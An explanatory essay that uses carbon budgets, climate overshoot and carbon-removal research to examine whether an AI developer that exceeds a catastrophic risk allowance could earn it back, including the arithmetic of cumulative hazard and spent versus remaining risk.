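# Earning back a catastrophic AI risk allowance: what carbon budget overshoot can and cannot teach

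## Carbon budgets and risk allowances

A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit while keeping global warming below a chosen limit with a stated probability. A risk allowance is the maximum catastrophic risk that a society, or a single actor such as a company developing artificial intelligence (AI), may run over a stated period. "Catastrophic" here means on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Both the budget and the allowance cap a running total, which raises the question of what happens when an actor exceeds the cap. Many climate scenarios include overshoot, in which the world exceeds the warming limit for a time and later returns below it by removing more carbon dioxide from the air than it emits (net-negative emissions). Whether a developer that has used up its risk allowance could earn some of it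 back through demonstrated safety gains depends on how similarly the two totals behave.

### Why warming follows the running total

Soot washes out of the air within weeks, so the harm it does depends mostly on current emissions. Oceans and plants take up roughly half of the carbon dioxide people emit, but much of the rest stays in the air for centuries. The temperature therefore depends less on any one year's carbon dioxide emissions than on the total since industrialisation began.

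Warming rises almost in a straight line with that sum, because two main effects roughly cancel over the range that matters for policy. Each extra tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before, because the gas already in the air absorbs most of the radiation at the wavelengths carbon dioxide absorbs best. But the oceans also absorb a smaller share of each extra tonne as they warm and acidify, so more of it stays in the air. Temperature stays nearly steady once emissions reach zero because two other effects also roughly cancel. The oceans keep drawing carbon dioxide out of the air, which cools the surface. Meanwhile, the deep water slowly catches up with the warmer surface and takes up less heat from it, which has a warming effect.

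*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope of 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The paper is part of a yearly update of the main numbers of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The slope is the best estimate from the IPCC's Sixth Assessment of 2021, which gave a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. At 42 billion tonnes a year, roughly what the world emitted in 2025, the slope implies a little under 0.02°C of warming from each year's carbon dioxide. Human-induced warming is increasing faster, by about 0.027°C a year, because of other greenhouse gases and the loss of cooling as sulphur pollution declines.

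A tonne of CO2 adds about the same amount to long-term warming whether it was emitted in 1950 or 2026. Cutting emissions slows the approach to a warming limit, but only reaching net zero emissions stops it.

### How large the carbon budget is

Forster and colleagues calculate the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C, the lower of the two limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Human-induced warming averaged 1.24°C above 1850–1900 levels over 2016–2025, and they expect gases and particles other than carbon dioxide to add another 0.10°C. That leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide, or about 360 billion tonnes at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. The count starts in the middle of the decade, because a ten-year average represents warming at its midpoint. The world emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025, and the team sets aside 7 billion more for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. These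 rounded figures leave about 140 billion tonnes. The published budget is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, and rounding can explain the difference. At 2025's rate of emissions, the published budget would last a little more than three years.

A carbon budget has to be stated with a probability because nobody knows the slope exactly, and 130 billion tonnes corresponds to a 50% chance of staying within the temperature limit. If the slope is steeper than 0.45°C, the same emissions cause more warming, and anyone who wants better than even odds has to plan for that case. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), a public dashboard built on the same estimates, puts the budget for an 83% chance at only 30 billion tonnes and expects emissions to exhaust it during 2026. Raising the chance from 50% to 83% therefore reduces the budget by 100 billion tonnes,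 more than two years of emissions.

Even the stated probability covers only the uncertainty in how the climate immediately responds to carbon dioxide. It leaves out any further warming that past emissions may still cause, and it depends on methane emissions falling by about half between 2020 and 2050. Forster and colleagues estimate that, depending on how such cuts go, the budget could be larger or smaller by about 200 billion tonnes, which is more than the budget itself. When they include more of these uncertainties, the budgets for a high likelihood of staying within low warming limits become negative, which means that past emissions already commit the world to exceeding those limits.

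On 10 November 2026 the Global Carbon Project, an international research consortium, announced its yearly accounts in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), which gives a newer figure for the remaining budget of 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the current rate. The project expects the world to emit 43.3 billion tonnes in total this year, about half a billion more than in 2025. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), which the leader of that study co-wrote, calls this a record and attributes the whole increase to land use, mainly peat fires and forest degradation in south-east Asia. June's figure of 130 billion tonnes belongs to a separate series, so the budget did not grow between June and November. The Global Carbon Project's previous edition gave 170 billion tonnes for a 50% likelihood, as Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon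 Budget 2025* (2026) records, so the budget shrank within that series.

Emissions are only part of the reason carbon budgets change. Forster and colleagues' budget for 1.5°C was also 130 billion tonnes a year earlier, although the world had emitted about 42 billion tonnes in between. According to Climate Change Tracker, human-induced warming had risen less than scientists expected, and this reassessment largely offset the year's emissions. Revisions can also shrink a budget. The current one is 370 billion tonnes smaller than the one the IPCC gave from the start of 2020, yet the world emitted only about 250 billion tonnes in those six years. Most of the remaining 120 billion reflects better modelling of the particles that cool the planet. Climate scientists can separate the effect of emissions from changes in the estimate, because instruments and fuel statistics track emissions independently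 of the estimated slope. A risk allowance has no comparable independent measure, so much of any apparent gain could turn out to be a change of opinion.

### A budget for risk

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known proposal for budgeting catastrophic risk in *The Precipice* (2020). He focuses on existential risk, which he defines as risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. Ord argues that humanity needs a "strict risk budget over our entire future", shared out with great care among the generations. He also calls this budget a non-renewable resource, which suggests that a generation could not replenish it.

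He has a numerical reason for budgeting over the whole future instead of century by century. If humanity brought existential risk down to 1% per century and held it there, catastrophe would arrive after 100 centuries on average, which is about 5% of the time our species has already existed. The chance of surviving those 100 centuries would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. Any constant risk, however small, makes catastrophe nearly certain over a long enough period.

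Ord's example of a falling risk starts at 1% per century and drops by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. Multiplying the chances of surviving each century gives a better than 90% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. He thinks such a decline is easier to achieve than it sounds, because institutions and knowledge developed now can lower the risk for many centuries, and because the supply of new man-made dangers may run out. He uses the term "existential security" for the resulting state, in which risk is low and stays low.

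A society could also keep its risk constant, rather than permanently reducing it, if the risk were small enough for the time span it cares about. To keep the total below 10% over a million years, the risk per century would have to stay under roughly one in 95,000. Whether the risk is constant or declining, an allowance has to specify the period it covers, because a 1% risk could be modest or reckless depending on whether it is per century, per year or per month.

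Proposed AI risk allowances cover much shorter periods than carbon budgets do. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) presents an economic model of rules for slowing AI development, describing the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI and measuring its risk by the month. Gan examines a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project that would limit the existential risk each leading company may create to, for example, 1% per month.

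### The arithmetic of repeated risk

To move between monthly, yearly and century-long figures takes a small amount of mathematics. The basic quantity is the hazard, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Divide a period into many short steps. If the hazard is h, the chance of getting through one step of length Δt is about 1 − hΔt, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of those terms. As the steps shrink, the product approaches e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard: the hazard added up over the whole period, or simply hazard times duration when the hazard is constant. The chance that the catastrophe happens at some point in the period, judged from its start, is the whole-period risk:

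whole-period risk = 1 − e^(−H)

Gan gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year, the cumulative hazard H is 0.12, and the whole-period risk is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. When H is small, it nearly equals the risk, which is why people often just add percentages. The two diverge as H grows, because H has no upper limit but a probability cannot exceed 100%. Gan adopts a worked example from the AI Futures Project in which the chance of catastrophe is 75% over a stretch of very fast AI progress, which corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

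Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Gan separates state hazard, which accrues for every month that a model of a given capability is in use, from step hazard, which accrues with each advance to a stronger model. During a pause in development, state hazard continues to accrue but step hazard does not. Both count toward the same H.

When the risks come as separate figures for separate periods, the product rule does the same job. If the risk in each period is r₁, r₂ and so on, then

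whole-period risk = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…

Each r has to be the risk in that period given survival of the earlier ones. The rule is then exact, even if the periods are not independent.

If each of two years carries a 1.5% risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving both is 0.985 × 0.985 = 0.970225, so the risk over the whole period is 2.98%. This is slightly less than 3% because the second year's risk applies only in the 98.5% of cases where no catastrophe occurs in the first. Cumulative hazard adds exactly, with each year contributing about 0.0151.

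Two more quantities matter for anyone hoping to earn an allowance back. Remaining risk is the chance that the catastrophe happens from now on, given that it has not happened so far. Spent risk is the risk of a stretch of time already survived, as it stood at the start of that stretch. Suppose that the danger in the example ends with the second year, and that nothing changes along the way:

| Moment | Spent risk | Remaining risk | Whole-period risk |
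|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year one | 0 | 2.98% | 2.98% |
| End of year one, no catastrophe | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.98% |
| End of year two, no catastrophe | 2.98% | 0 | 2.98% |

Remaining risk falls from 2.98% to 1.5% in the first year only because time has passed, since nobody has made anything safer. Whole-period risk stays at 2.98% because it is measured from the start. A 3% allowance for the two years would just cover this plan, but to a regulator who looked only at remaining risk, half of that allowance would appear to be available again after one year.

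Probability also plays a different role in the two schemes. A carbon budget is a quantity of gas, and the 50% probability attached to it reflects scientists' uncertainty about how the climate will respond to that gas. In a risk allowance, the probability is itself the quantity that the actor uses up. Emitting a tonne of gas and running a 1.5% risk both draw on a limit, but only the emission adds a physical substance that can be measured.

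Carbon dioxide is a stock, so a forest or a machine can take a tonne out of the air to make up for a tonne that a power station emitted, and the temperature responds, at least roughly, to the balance. A past risk of catastrophe leaves no stock to remove. If the catastrophe happened, and it was extinction, nobody is left to repay. If it did not happen, no later effort can make last year's 1.5% risk any smaller. A developer can still lower the risk in future years, but does that count as repayment that entitles it to run further risk, when nobody can remove the original risk?

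## How a climate overshoot is meant to be reversed, and what does not come back

Climate scientists call it an overshoot only if warming exceeds a limit and then falls back below it by a set date, usually 2100. In their review *Overshoot*, Reisinger, Fuglestvedt and colleagues (2025) point out that a world that passes 1.5°C and comes back suffers more climate damage than one that never passed it, though less than one that stays above it for good. Whether a path counts as an overshoot also depends on the limit. If warming peaks at 1.8°C and settles just under 1.7°C, the world has overshot 1.7°C but has exceeded 1.5°C permanently.

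### From the budget to the peak and back

An overshoot begins when emissions use up the carbon budget and warming crosses the limit. Emissions then keep falling until they reach net zero, when people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit. Warming peaks at about that time because the running total of emissions stops growing. After that, emissions are net negative, meaning people remove more than they emit, so the running total shrinks and the temperature falls.

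A carbon budget can cover three different periods. An exceedance budget runs until warming crosses the limit. A peak budget runs until net zero and determines the highest temperature. An end-of-century budget runs to 2100 and subtracts the carbon people have removed by then. In an overshoot, cumulative net emissions rise above the budget for the limit and may return to it by 2100. A government that quotes only its end-of-century figure can therefore describe a plan as within budget even though the total will exceed that budget for decades.

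Suppose the world emits 350 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between the start of 2026 and net zero, against the budget of 130 billion for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. It overshoots by 220 billion tonnes, which at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes is about 0.1°C. If net removal then runs at 5 billion tonnes a year, undoing the excess takes 44 years. To put dates on this, assume that emissions fall in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes a year and that net removal starts at its full rate as soon as they reach zero:

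| Moment | Year | Net emissions since the start of 2026 | Warming (best estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget runs out | 2029 | 130 billion tonnes | 1.5°C |
| Net zero, peak warming | 2042 | 350 billion tonnes | 1.6°C |
| Excess removed | 2086 | 130 billion tonnes | 1.5°C |

Warming stays above the limit for about 57 years. Both assumptions are optimistic, since emissions are still rising and no industry could start removing 5 billion tonnes a year overnight. For an 83% chance of staying within the limit, the budget is only 30 billion tonnes, so the same emissions overshoot it by 320 billion and the removal takes 64 years. The cooling from each tonne removed is also uncertain. Reisinger and colleagues put the net removal needed to lower warming by 0.1°C at 220 billion tonnes, with a range of 160 to 370 billion. At 5 billion tonnes a year, that would take 32 to 74 years.

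### How much overshoot the scenarios contain

The IPCC sorts emission scenarios by how warm the world gets. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two categories most relevant here. Scenarios with no or limited overshoot (C1) exceed 1.5°C by at most about 0.1°C, and those with high overshoot (C2) exceed it by 0.1°C to 0.3°C. At 220 billion tonnes of net removal per 0.1°C, reversing a limited overshoot takes up to 220 billion tonnes, and reversing a high one takes 220 to 660 billion. The worked example is at the top of the limited category.

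The IPCC has grouped "no overshoot" and "limited overshoot" scenarios together since its 2018 report on 1.5°C, when very few scenarios stayed below the limit throughout. Reisinger and colleagues think this made it normal to describe a pathway as limiting warming to 1.5°C even if it exceeds that level for decades.

Gross removal has to be larger than these net amounts because it must also cancel continuing emissions, such as those from aviation or heavy industry. Reisinger and colleagues constructed three pathways that peak at almost 1.7°C around 2050 and return to 1.5°C by 2100. One relies mainly on carbon removal, which climbs to more than 20 billion tonnes a year. Another cuts the remaining carbon dioxide emissions to about 2 billion tonnes a year by 2100. The third focuses on cutting methane emissions, which lowers the temperature fairly soon because methane breaks down in about a decade.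 Without extra removal, further cuts in carbon dioxide and methane could lower warming by at most about 0.2°C by 2100. If warming peaks much above 1.7°C, neither kind of cut is enough on its own. In the IPCC's database, no scenario that peaks above about 1.8°C returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

The size of the overshoot only partly determines how much carbon dioxide removal a scenario contains. Schleussner and colleagues found that removal late in the century is generally higher in the high-overshoot scenarios, but the two categories span similar ranges. Total removal up to 2100 depends mostly on how far a scenario cuts its remaining emissions of carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases.

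### What the world can remove today

People now remove 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, about 5% of gross emissions, according to the third edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, an independent assessment (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026). Net emissions of about 42 billion tonnes a year already include this removal, so none of it is available to undo an overshoot. Almost all of it comes from forests and soils, and the vast majority from planting trees (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026, *Current levels of CDR*, a chapter of the same assessment). Carbon in trees and soils can return to the air within decades through fire, drought or felling, while the warming from a tonne of fossil carbon dioxide lasts for centuries. People who plant a forest to undo an overshoot therefore have to keep it standing for centuries or replace the carbon it loses.

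Newer methods remove only about 2 million tonnes a year, a thousandth of the total. They include biochar (charcoal that farmers mix into soil), power stations that burn plant matter and bury the carbon dioxide, and machines that filter it out of the air. Edwards and colleagues report that this removal is growing by 40% a year. At that rate it would reach about 11 million tonnes in 2030, compared with 70 million in the most ambitious scenarios for 1.5°C. Companies have announced plans to remove far more than that growth would deliver, but in recent years they have built only about a fifth of the capacity they planned.

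Those scenarios require removing 8.75 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050, using all methods together, but countries have pledged 3.6 billion. The gap matters because, according to Carbon Brief's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world*, scientists expect warming to pass 1.5°C within the next decade, so the world can now meet that target only by exceeding it and then bringing temperatures back down.

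The 5 billion tonnes a year in the worked example is net removal. If 5 billion tonnes of annual emissions proved too hard to eliminate, gross removal would have to reach 10 billion tonnes a year, more than four times today's level, and stay there for 44 years. Costs range from under $10 to over $1,000 a tonne, and for most methods the upper estimates exceed $200. At $200 a tonne, the net removal alone would cost $1 trillion a year.

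It is also unclear who would pay. On the way to net zero, a government can make polluters pay for removal or take away their licences. Once a country removes more than it emits, Reisinger and colleagues note, too few polluters remain to fund the removal, and carbon pricing starts to cost the state money instead of raising it. They add that no major historical emitter, such as the United States or the European Union, has presented a robust plan for going beyond net zero. A later generation will have to pay to remove emissions that benefited the generation that exceeded the budget.

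### If the climate responds more strongly than expected

The overshoot categories describe median outcomes, so there are even odds that the actual outcome will be worse. Schleussner and colleagues argue that this makes overshoots look far more controllable than they are. A limited-overshoot scenario might exceed 1.5°C by 0.1°C on the median estimate, but by much more if the climate turns out to be more sensitive to emissions than expected.

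To measure the problem, they chose a pathway that looks safe, in which emissions fall to net zero by 2060 and warming peaks close to 1.5°C on the median estimate without net removal. They ran it through 2,237 versions of a simple climate model, each with different but physically plausible settings. In some versions warming peaked below 1.5°C, and in others it passed 1.5°C and kept rising after net zero. They then reran the pathway with net removal added, and calculated the cooling per tonne from the rerun with 20 billion tonnes a year because every version cooled at that rate. For each version above 1.5°C in 2060, they divided the excess warming by the cooling per tonne to get the net removal needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100.

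The middle half of the versions needed between zero and 400 billion tonnes of net removal by 2100, or up to 10 billion tonnes a year after 2060. So a pathway that needs no removal on the median estimate could easily need as much as a planned high overshoot. Most of the removal makes up for stronger warming than expected before net zero, but some counters warming that continues afterwards. Temperature is only roughly stable at net zero, and Reisinger and colleagues say that it could drift up or down by as much as 0.3°C over the following half-century. According to Schleussner and colleagues, countering an upward drift could take up to 200 billion tonnes by 2100, or 5 billion a year, at the 95th percentile. That is the entire removal effort in the worked example, so in such a climate its 44 years of removal would only hold the temperature steady, without reversing any of the overshoot.

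"Overconfidence in climate overshoot" concludes that the world should prepare several hundred billion tonnes of "preventive" carbon removal capacity in case the climate responds strongly. If it does not, people could use the same capacity to lower the temperature further. The paper suggests that this scale might be just about possible without taking too much land and water, but it would leave little removal for anything except this precaution and the emissions that are hardest to eliminate. A plan that already relies on all the available removal to reverse a deliberate overshoot has none left if the climate response turns out worse than the median estimate.

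The figures come from a simple model, and the team acknowledges that such models are poorly constrained when emissions are negative, because nobody has observed a world with negative emissions. The more detailed models used to calibrate them may also miss abrupt changes, such as peat fires and forests dying in droughts, which would increase the amount of carbon that has to be removed.

### Whether a tonne removed cancels a tonne emitted

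The arithmetic so far has assumed that removing a tonne of carbon dioxide cools the planet as much as emitting a tonne warms it. Zickfeld, Azevedo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Asymmetry in the climate–carbon cycle response to positive and negative CO2 emissions* by adding and removing pulses of carbon in a climate model. The pulses ranged from 100 to 500 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 10 to 50 years of global emissions, according to an account republished by the World Economic Forum (2021). The smallest pulse was the least that produced a detectable change in temperature. An emission raised atmospheric carbon dioxide by more than an equal removal lowered it. Zickfeld, a climate scientist at Simon Fraser University, warned in SFU News (2021) that assuming an exact balance could cause the world to miss its climate targets.

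The asymmetry arises because, when people remove carbon dioxide from the air, the oceans and plants release some of the carbon they have absorbed. Land loses more carbon as the concentration falls than it gains as the concentration rises, partly because extra carbon dioxide boosts plant growth less at higher concentrations.

Chimuka and Zickfeld (2026), in *Asymmetry in carbon cycle feedbacks and transient climate response*, ran a cleaner experiment. They let a climate model settle for 6,000 simulated years at twice the preindustrial CO2 concentration, so that leftover warming would not confuse the results. They then raised the concentration to three times the preindustrial level in one run and lowered it to the preindustrial level in another, following mirrored paths over about 43 years. Raising the concentration required adding about 800 billion tonnes of carbon, while lowering it by the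 same amount required removing 970 billion. Measured by concentration, removal was less effective than emission, as in the 2021 study.

In the model, removing carbon dioxide changed the temperature about 20% more per tonne than emitting it did. Removing 1,000 billion tonnes cooled the planet by about 0.44°C, while emitting the same amount warmed it by about 0.37°C. Overall, the planet cooled by about half a degree more as carbon dioxide fell than it had warmed as carbon dioxide rose. This happened because carbon dioxide has a stronger effect on temperature when there is less of it in the air, which outweighed the extra carbon that land and sea released.

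Other models disagree about whether emitting or removing a tonne has the stronger effect. In a 2025 conference abstract, Zickfeld and Chimuka compared removals across a range of climate models and found that the direction of the difference depended on the model. Reisinger and colleagues cite studies that found no discernible difference in global temperature when the same total was reached with or without an overshoot, and they expect any asymmetry to be small. A 20% asymmetry in either direction would change the 44 years in the worked example to roughly 37 or 53. Even with measured emissions, physical laws and dozens of models, climate planners still cannot say whether removing a tonne has slightly more or slightly less effect than emitting one.

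### What an overshoot leaves behind

Even a perfect return of the global average temperature would not restore each region's climate. Schleussner and colleagues compared overshoot with stabilisation in two detailed climate models. In the first model's overshoot run, 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon were emitted over a century and 1,000 billion were removed over the next. In its stabilisation run, emissions stopped at 1,500 billion, so both runs ended with the same total. The overshoot temporarily cooled the North Atlantic and nearby parts of Europe, which then warmed again, because of a delay in the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. The effects were weaker in the second model, which peaked at 3.0°C and came back to 1.5°C. Its Atlantic circulation recovered about a century after the peak and became stronger than in the run without overshoot.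 Rainfall patterns also differed between the overshoot and stabilisation runs in both models.

These simulated overshoots are more than ten times as large as the one in the worked example, and the models leave out meltwater from Greenland, which could hold back the circulation's recovery. The simulations are good evidence that regional climates can differ at the same global temperature, but poor evidence of how large those differences would be after an overshoot of 0.1°C.

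Sea level keeps rising as long as the oceans and ice sheets are adjusting to a warmer surface. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that each century spent above 1.5°C adds about 40 centimetres to sea level in 2300, on top of roughly 80 centimetres without any overshoot. The high-end estimate is about three times as much. They caution that the relationship comes from a particular set of scenarios and may not hold for others. If it holds for the worked example, the 57 years above 1.5°C would add about 23 centimetres, and no amount of later carbon removal would lower the sea again for many centuries.

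Lowering the temperature still helps. If warming fell by 0.03 to 0.04°C per decade instead of staying at its peak, the sea would rise about 40 centimetres less by 2300. Frozen ground and northern peat behave similarly, releasing carbon dioxide and methane as they warm. These emissions add about 0.02°C to global temperature in 2300 for each century of overshoot. That is the warming that about 44 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would cause, roughly a year of today's emissions, and somebody would have to remove that much as well.

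The harm to people depends on more than the temperature. Reisinger and colleagues give the example of repeated droughts during an overshoot, which leave children undernourished and push families deeper into poverty. Even after the rain returns, those families are less able to cope with the next drought. On the other hand, if the overshoot led cities to prepare properly for heat, a heatwave after temperatures came back down might kill fewer people than one of the same strength would have killed before, though this would not undo the deaths during the overshoot. Measures to bring the temperature down can also cause harm, since planting forests or energy crops on a large scale takes land from food production and wildlife.

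Economic losses can also be permanent, though economists disagree about how common this is. If a hot year only reduces that year's output, the economy recovers when the heat passes, but if it slows growth, the loss accumulates. A country that grows by 0.1 percentage points less each year for 57 years ends up about 5% poorer than it would have been, and it stays poorer even if growth returns to normal. Schleussner and colleagues suggest that overshoots might cause such lasting losses, especially in the poorest countries.

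People also have to prepare for the peak whether or not the temperature later falls. Schleussner and colleagues calculate that even if the damage were almost fully reversible, the prospect of a decline would affect only plans with a horizon of 50 years or more. The European Union's adaptation strategy has a horizon of about 30 years. A town that needs a higher sea wall for 1.6°C has to build it before anyone knows whether the temperature will return to 1.5°C.

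### The chance of crossing a tipping point

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly and sometimes irreversibly, as when an ice sheet collapses or the Amazon rainforest dies back. Passing a threshold briefly does not always trigger the change, because slow systems such as ice sheets take a long time to respond. The risk therefore depends on both how far and how long warming exceeds the limit. Reisinger and colleagues expect that most tipping points are less likely to be triggered if the temperature comes back down than if it stays high. The risk to the Amazon also depends on how much forest people cut down.

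Going back to 1.5°C may not remove the danger. Schleussner and colleagues cite research suggesting that the chance of crossing irreversible thresholds could stay substantial in the long run unless warming falls below 1°C. They do not estimate that chance for an overshoot of a given size, and Reisinger and colleagues judge that the evidence does not yet allow robust projections of risk during an overshoot. Tipping could matter more than all the harms described so far, but its probability lacks even the rough estimate that most of them have.

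The table sorts the effects of an overshoot by what happens to them if the global temperature returns to 1.5°C:

| Effect of the overshoot | What happens after the return |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide concentration | Comes back down, though land and oceans release some carbon as it falls |
| Global average temperature | Mostly returns, if removal is large enough and the climate does not keep warming after net zero |
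| Arctic sea ice | Recovers, years to decades late |
| Regional temperature and rainfall | Partly return, in some places decades to centuries late |
| Ecosystems | Some recover over decades to centuries, and others change permanently |
| Sea level and land ice | The sea keeps rising, more slowly than if the world had stayed warmer, and the lost ice does not return for thousands of years |
| Extinct species and human deaths | Nothing restores them |
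| Lost economic growth | May never be made up |
| The chance taken of crossing a tipping point | Nobody can take it back, whether or not the threshold was crossed |

The last row works like spent risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard of crossing a tipping point is 0.1% a year while warming is above the limit and zero below it. Over the 57 years in the worked example, the cumulative hazard is 0.057, which gives a total risk of about 5.5%. If people removed 10 billion tonnes a year instead of 5 billion, warming would be above the limit for 35 years and the risk would be about 3.4%. Faster removal reduces only future risk. If the 57 years pass without a crossing, the remaining risk is zero and the temperature is the same as in a world that stayed at 1.5°C throughout, but people in that world never faced the 5.5% chance of a crossing.

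## Whether planned carbon removal licenses delay

People who expect someone to remove carbon dioxide later may cut emissions less, or later. Climate researchers call this mitigation deterrence. Even if the removal happens, deterrence means a higher peak and more years above the limit. If it doesn't happen, the extra emissions stay in the air and the overshoot becomes permanent. An AI developer who expected credit for future safety work could be similarly tempted, but the climate dispute has gone on longer and has produced estimates of the effect and proposals for preventing it.

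### Why late removal looks cheap

Integrated assessment models combine a simplified economy with a simplified climate, and researchers use them to find the cheapest way of meeting a temperature target. Once modellers added carbon removal in the 2000s, a model could let emissions exceed the budget and remove the excess later. *The Carbon Removal Obligation* (Bednar 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, traces the decline in the lowest warming that scenarios could reach by 2100. It was around 3°C in the IPCC's 2001 report, 2 to 2.4°C by 2007, and 1.5 to 1.7°C by 2013. In 2018 the IPCC assessed scenarios that ended the century below 1.5°C. Global emissions kept growing throughout. Bednar attributes the decline in projected warming largely to removal and the option of overshooting.

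Removal looks especially attractive in these models because they discount future costs, counting a dollar spent later as less than a dollar spent now. The usual justification is that money invested today grows and that later generations will probably be richer. Suppose that removing a tonne costs $200 in any year. At a discount rate of 5% a year, removing a tonne in 2086, the end of the worked overshoot in the previous section, costs $11 in today's money. If avoiding that tonne now would cost $50, the cheaper plan in the model is to emit it and remove it later. At a 2% rate the removal costs $61, so avoiding the emission is cheaper.

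Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019) found in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* that lowering the discount rate from 5% to 2% reduced carbon budget overshoot from 46% to 16% and net-negative emissions over the century by about 300 billion tonnes. A large part of the planned overshoot therefore came from an economic assumption about how much weight to give the future.

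The discounting is sound if somebody actually invests the $11. If nobody does, the people alive in 2086 have to find the full $200.

### The case that removal delays cuts

The climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters made the best-known case against relying on removal in *The trouble with negative emissions* (Science, 2016). They called this reliance "an unjust and high-stakes gamble", because the people who would suffer if removal failed are mostly not the people who benefit from the emissions. They argued that governments should plan their emission cuts on the premise that removal will not work at scale, though they did not oppose researching it or even using it.

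If governments assume that removal will fail and it works, the world ends up cooler than planned, but if they assume that it will work and it fails, they cannot go back and make the cuts they skipped. In the worked example, the world stays at 1.6°C if the 44 years of removal never happen, and emissions might have stopped sooner if governments had not expected removal.

In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Markusson (2020) follow international climate policy from the early 1990s to the years after the Paris Agreement. They match each way of stating the goal (stable concentrations, percentage cuts, carbon budgets, temperature limits) with the technologies that experts and politicians were promising at the time. These included nuclear power and energy efficiency, then carbon capture at power stations, then carbon removal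 from the air. In their account, each new promise made the existing goal look achievable without immediate cuts, and when it fell short, a new goal and a new promise replaced them. This history suggests that the promises contributed to delay, but we cannot tell from it what governments would have done without them, since they might have cut emissions faster or abandoned the goals.

Removal can also help governments avoid admitting failure. The Paris Agreement neither mentions overshoot nor rules it out, and Reisinger and colleagues think the ambiguity has been politically convenient.

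### Estimates of how much abatement could be lost

McLaren (2020) attempted to put numbers on the effect in *Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques*. He took the amounts of removal and emission cuts in published scenarios and estimated what share might fail to happen for each of three reasons. His figures are in tonnes of carbon, and the table converts them to carbon dioxide:

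| Form of deterrence | How it adds emissions | Billion tonnes of CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution and failure | Removal replaces cuts in the plan, then never arrives or leaks back | 183–839 |
| Rebounds | Removal causes new emissions, for example by clearing land or by helping to extract more oil | 92–491 |
| Imagined offsets | Firms and governments skip further cuts because they hope that removal will cover them | 667–1,088 |

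Together these total about 940 to 2,420 billion tonnes. McLaren equates the upper end to as much as 1.4°C of extra warming, but at the slope used so far, the range would be 0.4 to 1.1°C. The third row supplies 45% to 71% of the total and is also the most speculative. It rests on a judgement that 17% to 27% of the necessary cuts are vulnerable to wishful thinking, a share nobody has observed. McLaren called the estimate preliminary.

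*Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* (Grant et al., 2021) uses an integrated assessment model instead. Such models usually set emissions in the 2020s as if the amount of removal available in the 2070s were already known. This study allowed for the possibility that removal would fail. With a 20% chance of failure, the cheapest strategy was to emit 3 to 17 billion tonnes less in 2030 than if removal were certain to work. The upper figure is about 40% of today's yearly emissions. A fairly modest doubt about removal is therefore enough to justify much faster cuts.

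They also modelled deterrence. When planners kept cutting emissions less because they expected removal throughout the century, warming exceeded the target by 0.2 to 0.3°C. When removal added to the cuts instead of replacing them, it took up to 700 to 800 billion tonnes more out of the air by 2100 and lowered warming by as much as 0.5°C.

Markusson et al., in *Beyond doing both*, combine the two studies into a claim that deterrence "could be causing" an overshoot of 0.3 to 1.5°C. This claim is stronger than the evidence, because both studies calculate what would happen if people behaved in a certain way, and neither measures whether they do.

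### What experiments and the record show

In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (2017), Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues gave 984 American adults information about different kinds of removal and then asked about climate policy. Those who read about removal in general, burning plant matter and burying the carbon dioxide, or machines that filter the air saw climate change as less of a threat, and people who felt less threatened supported emission cuts less. The pattern was stronger among conservatives. In some groups the information also increased support directly, which partly offset the loss. Reading about reforestation did not reduce the sense of threat, and it raised support for cuts among conservatives.

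A German experiment found no deterrence with a more controversial technology. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, told some participants about cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, then let everyone buy carbon offsets with real money. The informed group bought more. Perhaps they took such a drastic idea as a sign that climate change was serious.

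These studies provide some evidence about members of the public who have just read a page of text, but much less about finance ministers or oil companies, who have more to gain from delay and think about it for longer. Carton and colleagues (2023), in their literature review *Is carbon removal delaying emission reductions?*, attribute much of the disagreement to this difference, since some researchers look for deterrence in individual attitudes and others in politics and business.

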